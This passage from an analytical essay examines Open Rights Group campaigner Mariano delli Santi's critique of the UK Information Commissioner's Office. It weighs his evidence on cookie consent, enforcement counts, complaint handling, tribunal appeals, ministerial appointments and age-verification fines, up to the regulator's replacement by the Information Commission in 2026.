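In the complaint to the ICO, Open Rights Group (2024) argued that LiveRamp relied mainly on legitimate interests in its UK privacy notice but heavily on consent in its French one. The group considered both legal bases invalid because the tracking was too intrusive to justify on commercial grounds and too complicated for people to give informed consent. It also warned that someone who knew a person's email and old address might use the system to confirm that person's new address.

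LiveRamp told Computer Weekly that it complied with UK and EU law, and that its product for websites requires people's active consent (*Open Rights Group accuses LiveRamp of 'unlawful' data processing*). The ICO confirmed it was making enquiries after an audit of the company. Neither regulator appears to have announced a decision since.

### Cookie consent

Delli Santi's role in the debate on cookies is much clearer. UK law generally requires consent before a website stores advertising cookies on someone's device. The DUA Act lets ministers add exemptions through regulations, and in July 2025 the ICO asked for views on which "low-risk" kinds of advertising might qualify. ORG invited officials, campaigners and companies to a roundtable, which he wrote up that September in *Notes from ORG Adtech Roundtable on the Future of Cookie Consent Requirements* (2025).

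He supports the aim of helping advertising that does not track people, but thinks the ICO should act against illegal tracking before it relaxes any rules. Advertisers can already buy adverts that do not track people. However, these adverts face competition from tracking companies that ignore the law, and the intermediaries that run the auctions often reject adverts sold without personal data. An exemption from consent would remove neither obstacle.

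The reasoning is sound within its limits, but the evidence is thin. Participants spoke on condition of anonymity, so readers can't tell which claims came from people with inside knowledge of the auctions and which came from campaigners. He gives no figures for how many adverts the intermediaries reject.

His argument about the order of events is stronger. The ICO planned to say which kinds of advertising were unlikely to face enforcement, and the government would then change the law to match. Delli Santi replied that a regulator must enforce the existing law until Parliament or ministers change it. He also asked for a second consultation on a draft, and for an explicit rule that data collected under an exemption could not be reused for any other purpose.

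In his shorter post of 30 September 2025, *Is cookie consent going to change in the UK?*, delli Santi blames the ICO's tolerance for "thousands of illegal cookie banners". The post leaves out some of what the regulator has done. In November 2023, the ICO warned the UK's 100 most popular websites to make refusing cookies as easy as accepting them, and it later reported that 80% had complied. It has since reviewed the banners of the top 1,000. It also says targeted advertising will still need freely given consent.

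Open Rights Group (ORG) has also challenged "consent or pay", where a website offers people a choice between accepting tracking and paying a fee. In its April 2024 response, ORG argued that consent is not freely given if refusing costs money, and that websites could instead match adverts to the content of the page. It conceded that the EU's Court of Justice accepts the model in principle. The ICO removed the author's name from its published copy, so the argument may not be delli Santi's own. The ICO did not rule the model out, and its *Online tracking strategy update* (2025) refers to guidance from that January on how publishers can use it lawfully.

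The cookie exemptions are also moving ahead. SCL's *ICO issues online tracking strategy update* reported that the ICO would publish advice to the government on removing some consent requirements for advertising. Slaughter and May expect further exceptions.

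## Why does he say the data protection regulator is failing, and what would he change?

ORG complained to the ICO about Meta and LiveRamp, and neither complaint has led to a public ruling. Delli Santi thinks this is typical of the ICO. He thinks it relies on guidance and written criticism when it should issue orders and fines, and that it is too close to the ministers who choose its leaders. He wants a legal duty to investigate, a limit on repeated reprimands, a tribunal that can review how the ICO handles complaints, and a regulator that answers to Parliament.

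### Counting enforcement

In *ICO Alternative Annual Report*, Ohrvik-Stott, Killock and delli Santi (2024) counted 83 data protection enforcement actions by the ICO between April 2023 and March 2024. They took the actions from the list on the ICO's website, sorted them by sector and left out a freedom of information case. A reprimand carries no penalty, while an enforcement notice legally orders an organisation to change what it does.

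| Sector | Fines | Enforcement notices | Reprimands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | 1 | 2 | 28 | 31 |
| Private organisations | 22 | 20 | 7 | 49 |
| Third sector | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 23 | 23 | 37 | 83 |

The ICO appears more active in the private sector, but nearly all of those actions concern cold calls and spam, and a company that received both a fine and an enforcement notice counts twice. Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues found only eight actions against private organisations under the UK GDPR, though their appendix lists nine: a fine for TikTok, an enforcement notice requiring Serco Leisure to stop scanning its workers' faces and fingerprints, and seven reprimands. TikTok's £12.7 million fine, over its use of children's data, made up most of the £15.65 million in penalties that year.

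The website may also be incomplete. A freedom of information response from the ICO (2024) quotes a member of the public who noticed that the ICO's annual report counted ten enforcement notices under the Data Protection Act that year, while the website showed three. If the annual report is right, the ICO used this power about three times as often as the ORG count suggests. Ten is still few compared with the 11,680 data breaches that organisations reported to the ICO that year.

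### The Home Office

The ICO deliberately issued few fines against public bodies. In June 2022 John Edwards, then Information Commissioner, began a two-year trial in which the ICO would fine them only in the most serious cases. He argued that a fine cuts a public service's budget, so the victims of a breach "get punished twice". The only fine in the table went to the Ministry of Defence, for a leak that identified 245 Afghans and put their lives at risk.

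Delli Santi's main example of what went wrong is the Home Office, which the ICO reprimanded three times in 2022. One reprimand was for recording and publishing conversations with victims of the Windrush scandal, in which officials had treated long-settled Caribbean migrants as illegal immigrants. Another was for more than 22,000 late replies to people who had asked for their data. The ICO acted again in 2024 over a pilot scheme that tracked 600 migrants with GPS tags.

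The ICO's 2024 action against the Home Office was an enforcement notice, which is a binding order. Delli Santi and his co-authors recorded it correctly, but three months later he told MPs that it was "yet another reprimand" and showed that the department ignores reprimands. The mistake matters because he thinks a binding order should follow repeated reprimands. The Home Office's breaches also differed from one another, so they are weak evidence that it repeated a mistake after the ICO had criticised it.

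Plymouth City Council, Dorset Police and Devon and Cornwall Police are better examples. According to Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues, the ICO began trying in 2018 to get all three to clear their backlogs of requests for personal data, and six years later it sent each of them a "final reprimand".

In *Wanted*, a blog post of 16 July 2026, delli Santi wrote that 19 organisations had asked the ICO in 2025 to act on security failures in the Home Office's eVisas, the digital records of people's immigration status. The ICO had already received 851 complaints about the department. By his account, the ICO has taken no remedial action.

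### One complaint in 25,582

Citing a freedom of information response, delli Santi says the ICO took "regulatory action" in just one of the 25,582 data protection complaints it received in 2024. In his briefing for the Commons second reading, he made the broader claim that the ICO "acted upon only one complaint". Open Rights Group still uses the figure in its 2026 campaign, with the narrower wording.

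Regulatory action usually means a formal step such as a reprimand, an enforcement notice or a fine. ICO staff can also advise the person who complained, or write to an organisation and tell it to reply. Such a letter might get a patient her medical file, but her case presumably wouldn't count as regulatory action. The figure also leaves out enforcement that began with a breach report instead of a complaint, and probably any later action on complaints from 2024.

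If he reports the response correctly, the figure means that a complaint almost never leads to formal enforcement. It doesn't mean that the ICO ignored everyone else who complained.

Many people also wait a long time for any response to their complaints. The law firm Jenner & Block's *The ICO at a Crossroads* reports that new cases at the ICO grew by just over a quarter between 2022 and 2025, while open cases grew more than fourfold. Over the last two reporting years, the number of complaints with no response within the expected three months rose by 360%.

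### Why it is hard to challenge the ICO

Suppose Maya, the loan applicant, asks the lender for a copy of her data, gets no reply, and complains to the ICO. If she hears nothing from the ICO for three months, section 166 of the Data Protection Act 2018 lets her apply to the First-tier Tribunal, which can order the ICO to take appropriate steps to respond or to tell her how the complaint is going.

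But if the ICO replies that it will take no action, she has her response, and the tribunal can't decide whether it was right. In a 2026 case published by Open Court Data, the ICO had told a man that it would do nothing about his complaint against Sevenoaks council except keep it on record for two years. He disputed whether the ICO's responses to his various complaints were good enough, the kind of question section 166 doesn't cover.

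ORG's litigation helped to establish this limit. Killock and Veale challenged the ICO under section 166 after it closed their complaint about real-time bidding. In 2021 the Upper Tribunal ruled that the section covers procedural failures and gives no right of appeal on the merits, but the judges endorsed an earlier tribunal's remark that a review of the appeal routes was arguably overdue. In 2023, in a case brought by Ben Delo, the Court of Appeal confirmed that the ICO has broad discretion over how it handles complaints.

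Maya's remaining option against the ICO is judicial review in the High Court, which is slow and expensive. Delli Santi told MPs that people can use it to challenge a decision "on merit", but judges normally consider only whether the decision was lawful, so her position is worse than he described.

The lender has a much better way to challenge the ICO. If the ICO fined it or ordered it to change its practices, the lender could ask the tribunal to decide whether the ICO was right. The credit reference company Experian got parts of an enforcement notice overturned this way, and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, won its first appeal against a £7.5 million fine. This gives the ICO a reason to be cautious, because fining a company risks years of litigation and an embarrassing defeat, while closing a complaint carries very little risk.

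### A duty to investigate

In February 2025 delli Santi asked MPs to revive amendments to the DUA Bill that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had proposed in the House of Lords. None of those described here became law.

One proposed change would have given the regulator a clear duty to investigate infringements and apply the law diligently. The bill instead required it to consider innovation, competition, crime prevention and public security alongside data protection. Delli Santi replied that these aims don't conflict with enforcement, because companies that follow the rules lose business to those that break them. He quoted government guidance that regulators' duty to consider economic growth "does not legitimise non-compliance".

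The ICO defends itself by saying that it has limited resources and can prevent more harm by advising organisations early. Edwards said he wanted to move away from being "the regulator of no" and to tell companies how to comply. This is a reasonable aim, but Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues found that the ICO was doing less of this work too. Its audits fell from 94 to 64 in a year, and calls and live chats with its helpline fell by about a quarter in two years. They admit that people may need less advice than before.

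Delli Santi doesn't say how thorough an investigation would have to be, or how much investigating 25,000 complaints a year would cost. The *Alternative Annual Report* suggests a cheaper option, which is to make the ICO publish its reasons when it decides not to investigate a complaint above some threshold of seriousness. The DUA Act includes neither this requirement nor a duty to investigate, and he was still asking for the duty in July 2026.

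### A limit on reprimands

A second amendment would have limited how many reprimands the ICO could give an organisation before having to issue an enforcement notice or a fine. The *Alternative Annual Report* proposed a limit of one.

Edwards's double-punishment argument against fines doesn't explain why the ICO issued so few enforcement notices, which take no money from a public body beyond the cost of obeying the law. Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues point out that the ICO fined the Central YMCA, a charity, in April 2024, although charities' users suffer from budget cuts too. They suggest spending some of the income from fines on better data protection or on support for victims.

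In *The ICO isn't doing its job*, a post of 14 May 2026, delli Santi adds that the ICO's own review found a substantial rise in complaints about public bodies. He attributes the rise to the softer approach. He may be right, but people could also have become more aware of their rights.

The limit would have worked well for Dorset Police, which had the same backlog for six years. It fits the Home Office less well, because a department that large will eventually commit a second, minor breach unrelated to the first. ICO officials could then avoid the limit by sending private advice instead of a public reprimand, and the public would know less than before. A limit on reprimands for the same failure would be better. The DUA Act sets neither limit.

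### Tribunal review

Delli Santi also supported amendments that would let people ask the tribunal to review the substance of the ICO's response to their complaint. According to him, the government told the Lords that the tribunal was not "competent" to do this. He answered that the tribunal already rules on the merits when companies such as Experian appeal, so it must be able to do the same for individuals.

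He clearly has the better argument on competence. The harder problem is the number of cases, since even a small share of 25,000 complainants could overwhelm the tribunal. In November 2024, he and his co-authors wrote that the tribunal lacked the capacity for these appeals and proposed a new Data Rights Ombudsman to hear them. His evidence to MPs three months later doesn't mention the ombudsman or explain how the tribunal would cope. Parliament left section 166 as a remedy for procedural failures, so Maya still has no appeal on the merits.

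### Appointments and budget

Delli Santi's last major proposal is to move control of the regulator's budget and board appointments from ministers to a select committee, a cross-party group of MPs who scrutinise a department. He thinks the government should not choose the leaders of a body that regulates it.

His evidence starts with the appointment of Edwards. According to the 2021 vacancy notice, the new Commissioner should support the government's "deregulatory agenda". A group of 30 MPs and peers asked ministers to restart the recruitment. Edwards later supported the DPDI Bill, which several other watchdogs criticised. When it fell, he told staff that the ICO would look at which of the bill's proposals it could adopt without a change in the law. Delli Santi concedes that "correlation does not prove causation". Edwards may simply have agreed with the policy, but the notice shows that ministers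 were looking for someone who would.

Parliamentary committees had recommended similar changes in 2003, 2006 and 2014. However, the governing party normally has a majority on a Commons select committee, so the change would reduce ministers' influence without ending it. Committees are also short of time. The *Alternative Annual Report* itself quotes a Lords inquiry that called parliamentary oversight of regulators "reactive and piecemeal". It offers a committee veto over appointments as a compromise.

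Labour had already dropped a Conservative plan to let ministers set the regulator's priorities, a decision delli Santi welcomed. But it kept the power to appoint members of the regulator's board. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point*, the science department announced seven members of the new board in the summer of 2026, less than a week before the incoming Burnham government abolished the department.

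### Age verification

In March 2026 delli Santi criticised the ICO over its fine against Reddit. *Data law* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reported that the fine was £14.47 million, for failures in protecting children's privacy. Reddit had let users state their own age, so children under 13 could lie about theirs.

In *Break privacy to make privacy?* (2026), he argued that the fine pushes websites towards face scans, identity documents and behavioural profiling. He cited a breach at Discord, a chat platform, that exposed the identity documents of 70,000 users. He also accused age-check companies of reusing data for advertising, and said the ICO had not challenged them. Persona, one of these companies, disputes the accusation, and he later added links to its chief executive's rebuttals.

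His remedy, that the ICO investigate the age-check companies as well as the websites, is sensible. Spain's regulator did this when it fined the provider Yoti €950,000. He is less convincing when he argues that the checks are pointless because children can get around them with a drawn-on moustache or a virtual private network. A check that some teenagers defeat may still stop many younger children. The ICO and Ofcom, the online safety regulator, also say they don't expect companies to use methods whose risks to people's rights "outweigh the benefits", according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO and Ofcom*.

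The Reddit fine also weakens the claim that the ICO won't punish large companies. In the year to February 2025, the ICO issued no UK GDPR fines or enforcement notices against companies, according to a count by the Cambridge academic David Erdos that delli Santi cited to MPs. By March 2026 it had also fined and reprimanded Police Scotland, so it had not stopped fining public bodies.

### From the ICO to the Information Commission

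In his May post, delli Santi launched ORG's petition to "reset" the regulator. He repeated his demands for a right of appeal, a duty to enforce and independence from ministers, and added that senior staff should be stopped from moving straight to companies they regulated and that groups like ORG should be able to represent the public. ORG can already complain for people who authorise it, as it did in the Meta case, so he presumably means cases without a named complainant. Brian Plastow, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, signed the petition, according to his office's *Commissioner signs petition to reset the ICO*.

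By then the ICO had lost its leader, Edwards, who stepped back on 26 February 2026 during an independent workplace investigation into matters relating to him. The ICO (2026) announced on 10 June that the investigation had ended, and according to the ICO he resigned on 19 June. The Next Web reported in *The UK’s top data and AI regulator has quit* that he was the first commissioner to resign in the office's 40-year history.

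In May delli Santi blamed much of the ICO's decline on Edwards's leadership and on government interference. In July he put more weight on older problems, writing that the ICO had been similarly timid under the previous Commissioner and long before. The July account fits the facts better, since the ICO closed the real-time bidding complaint in 2020, before Edwards arrived.

The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026. All the legal powers that one person held under the old structure now belong to a board that decides collectively. This may make the regulator less dependent on its leader's views, but DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) confirms that its role and powers stay the same. Paul Arnold is its interim chief executive, and the government was still recruiting a chair when it opened.

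On 26 November the government launched an independent review of the Commission, led by the barrister Karon Monaghan KC. According to DCMS's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026), Monaghan will examine the Commission's culture, accountability and governance, including its relationship with its sponsoring government department, and should report in early 2027. That relationship is one of delli Santi's main concerns, but DCMS doesn't mention how often the regulator enforces the law in its description of the review.
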